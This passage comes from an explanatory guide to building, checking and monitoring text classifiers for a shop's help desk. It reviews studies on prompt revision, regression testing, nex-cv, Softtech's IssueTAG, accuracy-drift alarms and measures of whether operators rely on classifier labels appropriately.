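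6. The LLM proposes small edits, each of which adds or changes one criterion. The software tries them on the texts she has labelled, shows how many mistakes each edit would fix and how many it would cause, and lets her choose.

The last step gives the operator a suggested repair and an estimate of its side effects, both of which the students who sorted Enron emails kept asking for. But the estimate covers only texts that she has already labelled. If she has labelled no messages about declined bank cards, it won't show that an edit changes how they are classified.

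Sixteen students compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an automatic method that rewrites prompts freely to fit labelled examples. They built filters for either political hate speech or comments about food and culture, and each labelled 100 comments for testing. Both methods then revised the same starting filter three times, Promptimizer with the student's guidance and ProTeGi without it.

All 16 students preferred to guide the revisions, although they found it mentally demanding. They found Promptimizer's changes easier to understand when they guided them, and thought those changes improved the filter more. On the test comments, however, guidance made little difference to the filter's performance. Recall rose from 0.507 to 0.599 with guidance and to 0.598 without it. Precision ended at 0.717 with guidance and 0.732 without, but the difference was not significant.

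The published F1 scores, 0.756 and 0.749, can't be right because F1 never exceeds the ordinary average of precision and recall, which is 0.658 for Promptimizer. The table probably swaps the accuracy and F1 columns, which would make the F1 scores 0.638 and 0.630. The two methods are about equal either way.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the students may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a test of 100 comments might not reveal. They also acknowledge that the effort the students put in, or a few memorable examples, may have biased their judgement. This bias seems quite likely, since people in Honeycutt and colleagues' text experiments thought a classifier had improved when it hadn't changed. The stronger argument for Promptimizer is that its prompts remain readable. The automatic method produced a long block of text full of examples, which whoever takes over the shop's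 classifier next year would struggle to edit.

### Why five votes can agree on a mistake

Promptimizer gives each text the label that most of its five runs produced. Suppose a single run removes a particular comment with probability 0.7. The majority removes it if three, four or five runs do:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The vote therefore makes the result more predictable, provided the runs are independent. If every run repeated the first one, the probability would stay at 0.7. Promptimizer sends comments to the LLM in batches of five and shuffles their order between runs, because a comment's neighbours can affect its label. The shuffling prevents one order from influencing all five votes in the same way.

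But voting strengthens whatever tendency the LLM already has. If the comment should have stayed, a single run wrongly removes it 70% of the time, and the vote does so 84% of the time. Agreement between runs shows that the label is stable, but a misleading instruction can make a wrong label stable. If the instruction about harmful descriptions makes the LLM remove "Jessica is the best" in 98% of runs, all five runs will remove it about 90% of the time.

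This also affects which texts the user sees. A comment with a probability of 0.7 gets a split vote about 83% of the time, so the software will probably consider it for labelling. The comment about Jessica will rarely get a split vote. If too few comments get split votes, Promptimizer fills the list with comments the filter would catch, which gives the user another chance to see such mistakes. It does not add unwanted comments that all five runs let through, so an operator should also read some messages on which every run agreed, including messages the classifier left out of the label she is working on.

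### Three weeks with ten YouTube creators

Wang and colleagues built Promptimizer into a tool called Puffin and gave it to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators' channels ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. They made 41 filters, of which 23 were for unwanted comments such as spam, hate speech and scams. The other 18 found comments worth reading, including ideas for videos and questions about living with a spinal cord injury. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, made a filter for comments that promote political agendas or conspiracy theories, which YouTube's own settings couldn't target.

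Labelling the first 20 comments sometimes showed people that they hadn't decided what they wanted. The creator of the disaster channel thought his idea was clear until he had to choose between "catch" and "don't catch". This is a good reason to have the shop's operator label some borderline messages before she finishes a definition.

Some filters failed because the LLM saw only the comment. One creator wanted to remove comments that had nothing to do with the video, but Puffin gave the LLM no information about the video. Another creator's filter for personal attacks couldn't distinguish insults aimed at her from insults aimed at other commenters. Rewording the instructions can't fix this. To classify a message such as "It still hasn't arrived", the shop has to give the classifier the customer's earlier messages too.

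People were willing to let the software make most of the changes to filters that only collected comments for them, but they wanted to check the wording of filters that removed comments from their channels. The shop could make the same distinction between a label that only feeds a monthly report and one that triggers messages to a team.

Six of the ten creators were interested in continuing to use Puffin, and those who weren't usually said they had too few comments to need it. But the trial is weak evidence about everyday maintenance, because the researchers paid each creator $100 and required them to make a filter every week and revise filters at least three times. The trial also had no comparison group and relied on the creators' opinions of how well the filters worked. Running the LLM cost $20 to $30 per person per week, partly because of the five runs. To save money, the researchers loaded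 only the latest 1,000 comments at the start, which disappointed people with more than 10,000.

### Finding cases the instructions don't cover

Promptimizer relies on its user to notice the mistakes that reveal most gaps in a prompt. *Co-DETECT* (2025) presents a tool that looks for gaps before anyone reports a mistake. The user supplies draft instructions and 500 to 1,000 texts. An LLM labels each text and rates its confidence in the label. When its confidence is low, the LLM also writes a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". The software groups similar cases, and a second LLM turns each group into a more general rule and merges overlapping rules. The user adds the rules she agrees with to the instructions, editing them if necessary, and runs the classification again.

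At the shop, the tool might propose "When a customer wants money back for a parcel that never arrived, choose Refund." The rule is useful because it identifies a case the instructions didn't cover, but the choice of Refund is only the LLM's guess at the shop's policy. The delivery team may need to see these messages first. An interface should present the proposed label as a question, because an operator working through a long list could easily accept an answer that sounds sensible.

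Ten academics tried the tool on texts from their own research, but five of them were co-authors of the paper. Six agreed that it clearly identified relevant cases, and four worried that it might miss some. In an optional check, three participants found that the proposed descriptions fitted 33 of 41 texts.

Adding one round of rules also improved GPT-4.1's labels, though not by much. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions. For positive emotions it rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but the model had hardly ever recognised an emotion that the original instructions didn't explicitly mention. All three scores were still low.

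The tool's main weakness is that it relies on the LLM's confidence. If the shop wants messages about cracked lamps filed under Refund but hasn't written this down, the LLM may confidently choose Damaged item every time, so the tool will never flag the gap. *Co-DETECT* warns that rules built on a model's confidence may reinforce its biases, and recommends adding only rules that a subject expert has checked.

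Comparing several models is another way to find unclear cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs and three PhD students. The LLMs disagreed with one another more often on texts the students also disagreed on. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the people and between people and the more capable LLMs. Messages on which two or three models disagree are therefore a good place to look for unclear wording in the instructions.

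Disagreement won't reveal every mistake, though. *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) describes an LLM that picked out app reviews about ease of use. Even after the researchers had revised the prompt several times, the model's mistakes were unrelated to how certain the human raters were, and some were on reviews that people found easy. An operator who checks only the messages that are difficult for her or the models will miss mistakes like these, so she should also check a random sample.

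### Plain descriptions in daily use at Google

A team at Google has used this kind of classifier to sort comments from surveys inside its products. The system's first version, begun in late 2022, used trained classifiers. According to *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, few product teams adopted it because labelling enough examples took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand. In the second version, a researcher writes a name and a short description for each category, and Google's Gemini model sorts the comments every day. The description of "Poor performance", for example, lists slow speed, bugs and features that don't work, among other problems.

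People who know the product but not machine learning, such as researchers and managers, can now help maintain the classifier by editing category descriptions. Most of the work has gone into refining categories, and little into writing code. The team also found that taking part helped people understand and trust the system, which is encouraging for adoption, though trust is useful only if the labels are good.

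The team still needed hand-labelled comments to check the LLM's labels. One product group had old comments that a researcher had sorted by hand, so the team could calculate precision and recall, read the disagreements and adjust the prompt. A group without labelled comments would have to create them, which would use up some of the time the LLM saves. Interpreting the scores also took some expertise, and someone still had to write a little code to set up each classifier. The paper is good evidence that non-technical staff can take part in this work, but it gives no accuracy figures showing that their changes improve the labels.

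### Writing and revising a definition

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) offers the most careful method for deciding whether a mistake calls for new wording. Tai and Li tested it on instructions from two published political science studies, with researchers making the decisions. The version below adapts the method for a help desk and adds some steps from the other studies.

1. **Write down what belongs, what doesn't, and where the borderline cases go.** Each topic needs its own positive conditions. A topic such as Other, which covers whatever is left, needs them too. In a set of twelve categories of political violence, Other had the lowest F1, at 0.40.
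2. **Have a colleague label some messages using only the written definitions.** This shows which of the team's rules are still unwritten. For one of the published sets of instructions, the original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78 after training and discussion, while outsiders working from the text reached about 0.43. An LLM is in the same position as the outsiders.
3. **Run the classifier on messages with known labels and find the pair of topics it confuses most.**
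4. **Read five to ten of those mistakes and decide what caused each one.** The table below gives four possible causes.
5. **Change one definition at a time.** Record the old wording, the new wording and the mistake it should fix, and keep the model and its settings the same. If the operator changes three definitions at once, she won't know which one helped.
6. **Try the new wording on messages that played no part in writing it.** An edit can fit the five messages on her screen and fail on the next fifty.

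| What the written definition supports | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly the label on record | The LLM misapplied a clear rule | Leave the wording alone and try an example or another model |
| Clearly the LLM's label | The label on record is wrong | Correct the record |
| Neither label clearly, but the topic's purpose settles the matter | The wording is incomplete or contradictory | Rewrite it |
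| Neither label, and the shop has never decided | The policy has a gap | Ask whoever is responsible to decide |

Tai and Li rewrite a definition only if the same fault in its wording explains most of the mistakes they read. This rule would have helped the people in the 15-minute experiment, who often adjusted their prompts to fit a few comments. On new texts, the revisions in both published cases reduced the errors they targeted. Some revisions helped one LLM but not another, so the shop should repeat the last step whenever its supplier changes the model.

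The way a revision fails can suggest the cause. If an edit has no effect, the topic's name or its old examples may be outweighing the definition. To check whether the name is responsible, a developer can replace all the topic names with codes such as L001 and run the same messages again. If fixing one mistake brings back an older one, two sentences in the prompt probably conflict. If the same message gets a different label each time, the wording may not make clear which label applies. If the prompt keeps growing because the operator adds an example for every complaint, she probably needs to find the rule those examples have in common.

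## Checking a change and noticing when accuracy falls

After correcting a classifier, an operator will probably test it on the message that prompted the correction. That message usually passes, because she wrote the correction for it. A pass shows that the correction took effect, but not how it affected other messages. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can noticeably change an LLM's labels, especially in tasks that require interpretation. An edit about vouchers may therefore change the labels of unrelated messages. The operator's general impression is also unreliable, since people can believe a classifier has improved when it hasn't changed at all.

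### Six messages fixed and two broken

Suppose the shop has a test set of 50 messages. The old prompt labels 36 correctly and the new one labels 40 correctly, so accuracy rises from 72% to 80%. The edit corrects six labels but introduces two new errors.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce this result. If the edit made no real difference, each of the eight messages would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. There are 256 possible outcomes of eight tosses, and 28, 8 and 1 of them give exactly six, seven and eight heads. The probability of at least six fixes is therefore:

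(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.145

Suppose an edit fixes six messages in a test set of 50 and breaks two. A two-sided test also counts the equally surprising reverse, six broken and two fixed, which doubles the one-sided probability to p ≈ 0.29. The edit may well be good, but 50 messages are too few to tell. With the same proportions in a test set of 200, or 24 fixed and eight broken, p would be about 0.007.

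The more edits an operator tries, the more likely it is that one will look good by chance. If she tests ten useless edits, and each one changes eight labels at random, the probability that at least one edit fixes six or more of its eight is about 79%. She should therefore check the winning edit on messages she hasn't used yet.

A p-value also doesn't tell her what to do next. It is more useful to show the fixed and broken messages side by side:

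| | Message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | "My voucher was declined at the checkout" | Payment | Gift card |
| Fixed | "The code on my gift card doesn't work" | Login | Gift card |
| Broken | "My card was declined twice" | Payment | Gift card |
| Broken | "Which cards do you accept?" | Payment | Gift card |

Both broken messages are about bank cards, so the new description is too broad and needs an exclusion. Reading all eight messages takes little more than a minute. The operator can also decide that one broken label matters more than several fixed ones, for example if the mislabeled message reports a dangerous lamp.

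Retraining a classifier can change some labels for reasons unrelated to the correction. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, retrained BERT classifiers on the same data and changed only the random starting point. On four standard language tasks, accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test texts went from right to wrong. Switching to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy on one task by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of the texts went from right to wrong. A developer can measure this effect in the shop's classifier by retraining it once without the correction. If three messages go from right to wrong in that test, the operator has no good reason to blame her correction when two do so after it.

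Combining several models reduces the problem. When Xie and colleagues let five BERT models vote, the share of broken texts fell from an average of 4.3% to 1.9%.

### Which messages to test on

*A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends starting with a couple of hundred hand-labelled texts for a yes-or-no task, and putting label quality before quantity. A help desk with many topics will need more, because a random sample of 200 messages might contain only four about gift cards.

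The test messages must also be new to the classifier. Customers often send nearly identical messages, and a trained classifier can get a test message right because it learned from a copy. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) studied this in systems that sort purchases by short item descriptions. Which model did best depended on whether the test allowed repeats, and accuracy on new descriptions was only about 32%. The software should therefore remove test messages that also occur in the training data, or at least report their results separately.

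### Testing whether a chatbot knows when to decline

An ordinary test set contains only questions that have a correct topic. A chatbot also gets questions it can't answer, and it should pass these to a person. Jobpal, the recruitment chatbot company, built a measure called nex-cv to test whether a chatbot picks the right topic and recognizes questions it can't answer. Jobpal's project managers, who weren't developers, could run nex-cv themselves.

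The measure treats some rare topics as if the company had never thought of them. *Evaluation and Improvement of Chatbot Text Classification Data Quality* gives the algorithm, which would work as follows on 200 labelled questions from the shop:

| Topic | Examples | Used for training | Used for testing | Correct response in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 70 | 56 | 14 | Delivery |
| Refund | 50 | 40 | 10 | Refund |
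| Payment | 30 | 24 | 6 | Payment |
| Login | 20 | 16 | 4 | Login |
| Gift card | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Gift wrapping | 7 | 0 | 7 | Decline |
| Trade accounts | 6 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Recycling | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Press enquiries | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |

1. Starting with the rarest topic, the software collects topics until they hold 15% of all examples. Here that takes the last five topics, with 30 examples between them.
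2. It divides each of the four common topics at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It also divides the rare topics, but keeps each one whole. One in five, here Gift wrapping, goes into the test set without a label. The other four go into the training data as usual.
4. It trains the classifier on 159 questions and tests it on the other 41. If the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, the software suppresses its guess and counts the question as declined.

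Suppose the classifier gets 27 of the 34 ordinary questions right, or 79%. Of the seven questions about gift wrapping, it leaves three unlabeled, which counts as correct, and confidently files the other four under Gift card. Its score is (27 + 3) / 41, or 73%. Without the gift-wrapping questions in the test, those four mistakes would have gone unnoticed until a customer asked for wrapping paper and got an answer about vouchers.

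The draw is random, so the software repeats the whole procedure. The published code for *nex-cv* (Kuksenok and Martyniv, 2019) runs it five times with a threshold of 0.5 and saves sample cases for people to inspect. A second setting treats every topic with fewer than five examples as rare, and a third holds out no topics, which should give about the same result as ordinary cross-validation.

Another score, carefulness, is the share of declined questions for which the classifier's suppressed guess was wrong. If the classifier also declined three ordinary questions, and one of those guesses was right, its carefulness is 5/6. A low score means the threshold mostly suppresses correct guesses.

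The main weakness of nex-cv is that it draws every test question from the company's own collection. A rare topic such as gift wrapping is still about shopping, so the test doesn't show how the classifier handles questions unrelated to shopping. The test also misses questions that customers phrase in ways nobody has recorded.

### From 40% to above 70%

In one jobpal project, the share of questions the chatbot answered without human help had fallen to 40%. Recruiters were frustrated to see questions they had dealt with before. The chatbot had only about 1,000 examples for about 200 topics, an average of five per topic.

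A project manager used nex-cv to rank the pairs of topics that the classifier confused most. People then reviewed the worst two or three pairs, fixed the examples and ran nex-cv again. The project manager explained each change to the recruiters in calls and emails. The collection grew by 25%, and the share of automatic answers rose above 70% and stayed there. The list of the two or three worst topics was the most effective display.

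This result is encouraging, but it comes from one project without a comparison. The share of automatic answers also doesn't measure how many answers are right, since Jobpal could have raised it just by lowering the confidence threshold. The paper doesn't report how many of this project's automatic answers the recruiters confirmed before and after the repair.

Jobpal's staff also judged whether answers from six poorly performing chatbots seemed reasonable. *Evaluation and Improvement of Chatbot Text Classification Data Quality* reports that their ratings were consistently higher than the automatic scores. The gap was very large for four of the chatbots because recruiters had created overlapping topics with similar answers. The classifier could choose the "wrong" topic, with low confidence, and still give an adequate reply. A test set would count this as a mistake, and the right fix is to merge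 the topics. The same confusion would do more harm at the help desk, where each topic goes to a different team.

### Growing a test set while editing a prompt

Many people who maintain LLM classifiers have no test set at all. The practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* mostly changed a prompt, looked at a few outputs and trusted their impression. One said that a proper human review was possible only about once a month. The paper presents a tool that builds a test set as a by-product of editing:

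1. An LLM reads the prompt and writes texts that the prompt probably doesn't settle. The user marks the classifier's responses as correct or incorrect.
2. For each incorrect response, she gives a reason, either her own or one the LLM suggests.
3. The LLM writes three similar texts, and she labels those too. This shows whether her reason holds beyond a single case.
4. The LLM proposes a change to the prompt, which she can accept, edit or reject.
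5. The tool adds all the labelled texts to the test set, runs the new prompt on the whole set and shows the old and new responses side by side. A second LLM gives each new response a provisional mark, which she can overrule.

Sixteen students in South Korea spent ten minutes with the tool and ten with a plain prompt editor. They wrote moderation rules for a campus forum and for restaurant reviews. All of them used chatbots often and had taken a university course in AI or had similar experience, so they knew what a test set was. After each task, they labelled 20 real posts that were not used in the editing.

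| Average per person | Plain editor | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Length of the prompt in words | 81 | 111 |
| F1 on the 20 posts | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The gain in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024). With the plain editor, four students' edits changed none of the 20 labels, while with the tool, every student's edits changed at least one. But the plain editor also lacked the LLM's suggestions for wording the prompt, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from having more test texts. The study also used only 20 posts per person.

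Several students said that concrete borderline texts helped them decide how much criticism their rules should allow, and one found it useful to see the old and new results at a glance. They also complained that the generated texts were often too similar and that some borderline cases fitted neither "correct" nor "incorrect". One student wanted to hide texts whose responses never changed, because the test set would keep growing. Another worried that users would stop thinking and leave the marking to the second LLM.

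A test set built this way is deliberately difficult. About half of the texts the students added with the tool exposed a mistake at some point, compared with about a quarter of those added with the plain editor. Accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use. An operator therefore needs both a random sample for measuring accuracy and a growing list of past mistakes and borderline cases for checking that an edit hasn't broken anything.

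### A less accurate classifier that saved time

The best account of a classifier in daily use comes from Softtech, which writes software for Turkey's largest private bank. Softtech receives about 350 reports of software problems a day, written by help-desk clerks, most of whom have no technical training. The clerks used to assign each report to one of about 50 development teams, using spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams. Misassigned reports usually went back to the help desk, and some went back and forth several times.

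*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2020) describes IssueTAG, the classifier that took over this job. Aktas and Yilmaz chose a simple method that weighs words because it was the most accurate they compared and took minutes to train. They also tested how quickly training data goes out of date. Classifiers trained on the month just before the test month were right 73% of the time on average, while one trained on a single month a year earlier was right 52% of the time. Training on all of the previous 12 months raised accuracy to 82%, so Softtech retrains the classifier every month on the past year's reports.

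For three months, clerks could press a button to see the classifier's suggestion, then accept or change it. On 12 January 2018, IssueTAG began making all the assignments. At the same time, Softtech stopped letting clerks alter assignments and had teams that received the wrong report pass it on directly instead of returning it.

The classifier was slightly less accurate than the clerks (0.831 against 0.864), but the average time to resolve a report fell from 3.26 days to 2.61. The clerks had spent about 30 seconds on each assignment, so the system also saved about five months of one person's work per year.

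These results conflict less than they seem to, because the new rules made each mistake quicker to correct. Aktas and Yilmaz credit the classifier and the rules together. Their study can't separate the two effects because it compares the two months before the launch with the two months after it, and the later reports may also have been easier to resolve. Softtech might have saved much of the time if clerks had kept assigning reports and teams had been allowed to pass them on. A help desk should therefore measure both how many messages are misrouted and how long those messages take to reach the right team.

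Fourteen of the 30 support staff who received the reports answered a survey. All 14 agreed that the system shortened resolution times, and 11 agreed that it was useful. One who disagreed explained that a wrong assignment still causes delays when nobody knows the right team, or when that team refuses the report. The survey did not include the clerks.

### Explanations that staff asked for after the launch

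Soon after the launch, staff began to phone and ask why their team had received certain reports, especially misassigned ones. Aktas and Yilmaz hadn't expected this. They used LIME to list the six most influential words for an assignment, then showed the same 14 people 130 recent assignments with explanations. Staff found 123 of the explanations helpful. They also rated how far they trusted each assignment:

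| Rating | Correct assignments | Wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 109 | 10 |
| Not sure | 8 | 2 |
| Untrustworthy | 0 | 1 |

Staff thus trusted 10 of the 13 wrong assignments. Aktas and Yilmaz think that these reports lacked the information needed to identify the right team, and that staff would therefore have made the same mistakes. This is plausible, and *Spend Classification Without Leakage* found a similar limit, estimating that no classifier reading only the text could exceed 79.4% on one set of short descriptions.

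But the explanations may also have persuaded people, since six sensible words from a report can make almost any related team look like the right choice. The staff had also handled these reports the week before, so some may have remembered that an assignment was wrong and used "trustworthy" to mean that the mistake was understandable.

The survey doesn't show which reading is right because nobody rated the assignments without explanations. Removing the six words would lower people's trust in the wrong assignments if the explanations were persuasive, but would change it little if the reports lacked information. Thirteen wrong assignments are also too few for a precise estimate.

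Whatever the cause, the ratings were almost useless as a check. Staff trusted 119 of the 130 assignments, and 109 of those (92%) were correct, compared with 90% of all assignments. Softtech would have learned little by asking staff to approve assignments after reading the explanations.

Participants called only one assignment untrustworthy, and that case suggests that the display should explain the classifier's second choice alongside its first. The report contained "telegram", a term the bank uses when it opens credit accounts. The explanation showed the word counting against the team the classifier chose, and the participant objected that it should have counted in favour. "Telegram" was the strongest word supporting the classifier's second choice, which was correct. If she had seen both explanations together, she might have picked the right team.

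### An alarm for falling accuracy

Softtech can measure accuracy without extra labelling. Each team closes the reports it resolves, so the team that closes a report serves as the correct label. This undercounts the classifier's successes somewhat, because a report that needs several teams counts as a mistake if the last team wasn't the classifier's first choice.

Aktas and Yilmaz feed the daily accuracy figures into a method called PELT, which looks for points where the average changes. It divides the days into stretches, gives each stretch its own average and looks for the division with the lowest total:

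total = misfit + penalty × number of changes

The misfit is the sum of the squared distances between each day's accuracy and the average for its stretch of days. Suppose accuracy on ten days is 86, 84, 85, 86, 84, 80, 81, 79, 80 and 80%. With a single average of 82.5%, the misfit is 68.5. With one average for the first five days and another for the last five, it is 6. If the penalty for a change is 20, the total with one change is 26, which is less than 68.5, so the method reports a change after the fifth day. With a higher penalty, the method raises fewer alarms but misses smaller drops.

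The method found three changes in Softtech's records from December 2016 to June 2019. The first came when the bank moved part of its core system to new technology and split one team's work among three others. The clerks' accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.819. The second came about two and a half months later, when the clerks had adapted and their accuracy was back to 0.879. The third was the launch of IssueTAG. The method found no changes after that, perhaps because of the monthly retraining.

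To test the alarm on known drops, the researchers simulated 100 normal days with an average accuracy of 85%, followed by 100 days of decline. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

| Size of the drop | Average days to detect a sudden drop | Average days to detect a gradual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.7 | 31.0 |
| 10 points | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| 15 points | 1.6 | 15.7 |
| 20 points | 1.3 | 13.4 |

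The gradual drops were spread evenly over the 100 days, so in a five-point decline, accuracy had fallen by only about 1.6 points when the alarm came after 31 days.

There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. Aktas and Yilmaz don't report how often the alarm went off on normal days, and a very sensitive alarm would also detect drops quickly. The simulation assumes that each day's accuracy is known immediately, but at Softtech the average report took 2.6 days to close. Misassigned reports probably take longer, so accuracy on the most recent days would look higher than it was.

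A small help desk also has noisier figures. If an 85% accurate classifier handles 30 checked messages a day, chance alone typically moves its daily accuracy by about 6.5 points. The shop would need about a week of messages to get figures as steady as those in the simulation. It should also chart the larger topics separately, since overall accuracy can stay high while one topic fails. Each alarm should open the messages that triggered it, with a summary such as "Payment: 23 messages passed to another team since Monday, up from 9."

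### When nobody supplies the correct labels

Many classifiers have no equivalent of a closed report. If a moderation system wrongly leaves a post online, nobody may ever record the mistake. Developers often monitor the texts and the classifier's outputs instead. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) recommends watching how often the classifier assigns each label and how far new texts are from the label's usual texts. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for toxicity moderation, also monitors the classifier's uncertainty and tracks posts about identity separately, because averages over all posts can hide a change in a small group.

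These signals can mislead in both directions, as three events at the shop would show:

| Event | What the signals show | What happens to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A postal strike brings a flood of delivery questions | Delivery's share jumps | Probably nothing |
| The shop starts selling furniture, and customers ask about assembly | New texts lie further from the usual ones | It falls, because no topic fits |
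| The shop moves cracked lamps from Damaged item to Refund | Nothing | It falls, because the old label is now wrong |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, warns that a shift in the data may not affect performance, as in the postal strike. The cracked lamps are the more serious problem. The messages and the classifier's responses are the same as before, so no monitor that relies only on these can detect the problem. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this with credit data. When the researchers changed only the correct labels, all their label-free measures were identical to those for unchanged data.

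A gradual decline can also go unnoticed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) modelled a classifier for mental-health data whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that didn't use labels gave no reliable warning. Their occasional alarms began before the decline and didn't track its size. An alarm based on correct labels went off soon after the decline began if the labels arrived at once, but with realistic delays of months or years, it never went off during the simulation.

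Somebody therefore has to label a new random sample of messages regularly. If accuracy is about 85%, a sample of 100 messages measures it to within about seven points, and 200 messages to within about five. At ten seconds per message, labeling 200 takes just over half an hour. The person should choose a topic before seeing the classifier's label, so that it doesn't influence her choice. Messages that teams pass on to one another are useful extra evidence, but they don't include messages that the wrong team answered without complaint.

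Choosing carefully which messages to label can reduce the work. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method for detecting such changes needed 99% fewer labels than the best existing method on data from the telecoms company Ericsson, and that its alarms were more precise. A developer would have to set it up, so a random sample is still easier for most help desks to start with.

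An LLM classifier also needs checking when the supplier replaces the model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of openly available models on questions, mathematics and programming. Newer versions failed on some problems that the older ones had solved, even when the newer versions were better on average. Low confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions, the task most like choosing a label, but no signal worked best on every task. An operator therefore can't count on knowing in advance which messages the classifier will start to mislabel after an update.

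*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled texts and running it again after every update. In its example log, agreement with people, corrected for chance, falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after one update, which counts as a pass. It later drops to 0.53 after a technical change, which triggers a warning.

Using the fixed set and the fresh sample together helps the operator locate a fault. If accuracy falls on the fixed set, the model or the prompt has changed, and she can ask the supplier or check the record of edits. If it falls only on the fresh sample, the cause is probably new kinds of message or a new rule at the shop. She should then read the mistakes, correct any labels in the fixed set that the new rule has made wrong, and add some of the new messages to that set.

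## Testing whether operators understand the interface

A test set measures the classifier, but not the people who use it. Before the shop relies on a new interface, someone has to find out whether operators accept the right labels, question the wrong ones and choose repairs that work. Suppose the shop tries adding an explanation to every label and gets these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
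|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85% | 93% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 60% | 77% |
| Gap between the two | 25 points | 16 points |
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The operators trust the classifier more, but the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong labels has shrunk. This gap measures how well they tell the two apart, but it inevitably shrinks somewhat as both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory allows for this by converting each rate to a position on the normal curve before subtracting, and the result falls only from 0.78 to 0.74. So the explanations have hardly changed the operators' ability to spot mistakes, and have mainly made them more willing to accept any label.

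Overall accuracy would hide this. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, operators without explanations make 195 mistakes, rejecting 135 right labels and accepting 60 wrong ones. With explanations they make 140 mistakes, but accept 77 wrong labels. If half the labels in the test were wrong, the same acceptance rates would produce 375 mistakes without explanations and 420 with them. The shop should therefore look at the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels separately, and weigh them by how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a right label wastes half a minute, while missing a report of a dangerous lamp could be serious.

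*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) split its results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence by whether the model had answered correctly. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people on the 46 questions it got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
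|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust ratings | Whether operators are willing to use the interface | Whether they trust the right labels |
| Predicting the label of a new text | Whether they have a working idea of how the classifier decides | Whether they could repair it |
| Accepting or rejecting labels | Whether they catch mistakes | Whether they know the cause |
| Time taken | What the interface costs in daily work | Whether quick answers are confident or careless |
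| Quality of the classifier after correction | Whether operators can turn what they know into a repair | Whether a failed repair is the fault of the interface, the operator or the classifier |

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines two forms of prediction test. In forward simulation, people see a text and an explanation and predict the label. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with its label and explanation, then predict what the model will do with an edited version. The second form includes questions such as "What happens if we delete Dora's signature?", which are closer to what an operator needs to know for a repair.

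Operators can do well on either form without understanding the classifier. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and always names the correct topic will predict 90% of its labels. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a useful check in which people first classified 20 texts from each collection without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The first round shows how well they would predict using common sense alone. The test should also include many messages that the classifier labels in surprising ways.

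Acceptance has a similar problem, because an operator who accepts Refund may have been going to choose it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and in 20 of them people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** when the operator's first answer is wrong and the label is right, how often she switches to the label.
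- **Relative self-reliance:** when her first answer is right and the label is wrong, how often she keeps her answer.

Suppose an operator starts with the wrong topic for 10 messages that the classifier labelled correctly, and switches to the classifier's label on 7 of them. She starts with the right topic for 20 messages that it mislabelled, and keeps her answer on 12. She switches when she should 70% of the time and keeps her answer when she should 60% of the time, and a good interface should raise both rates. This test probably overstates how well she uses the classifier in everyday work. Raees and Papangelis list techniques that make people think for themselves among the few that improved their use of AI advice, and deciding before seeing the classifier's label is likely to help in the same way.

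All these figures depend on the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of medical images, the measured rate of over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers left out ambiguous images. Messages can be ambiguous too. An operator who accepts Damaged item for the message about the cracked lamp may be right even if the key says Refund.

### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

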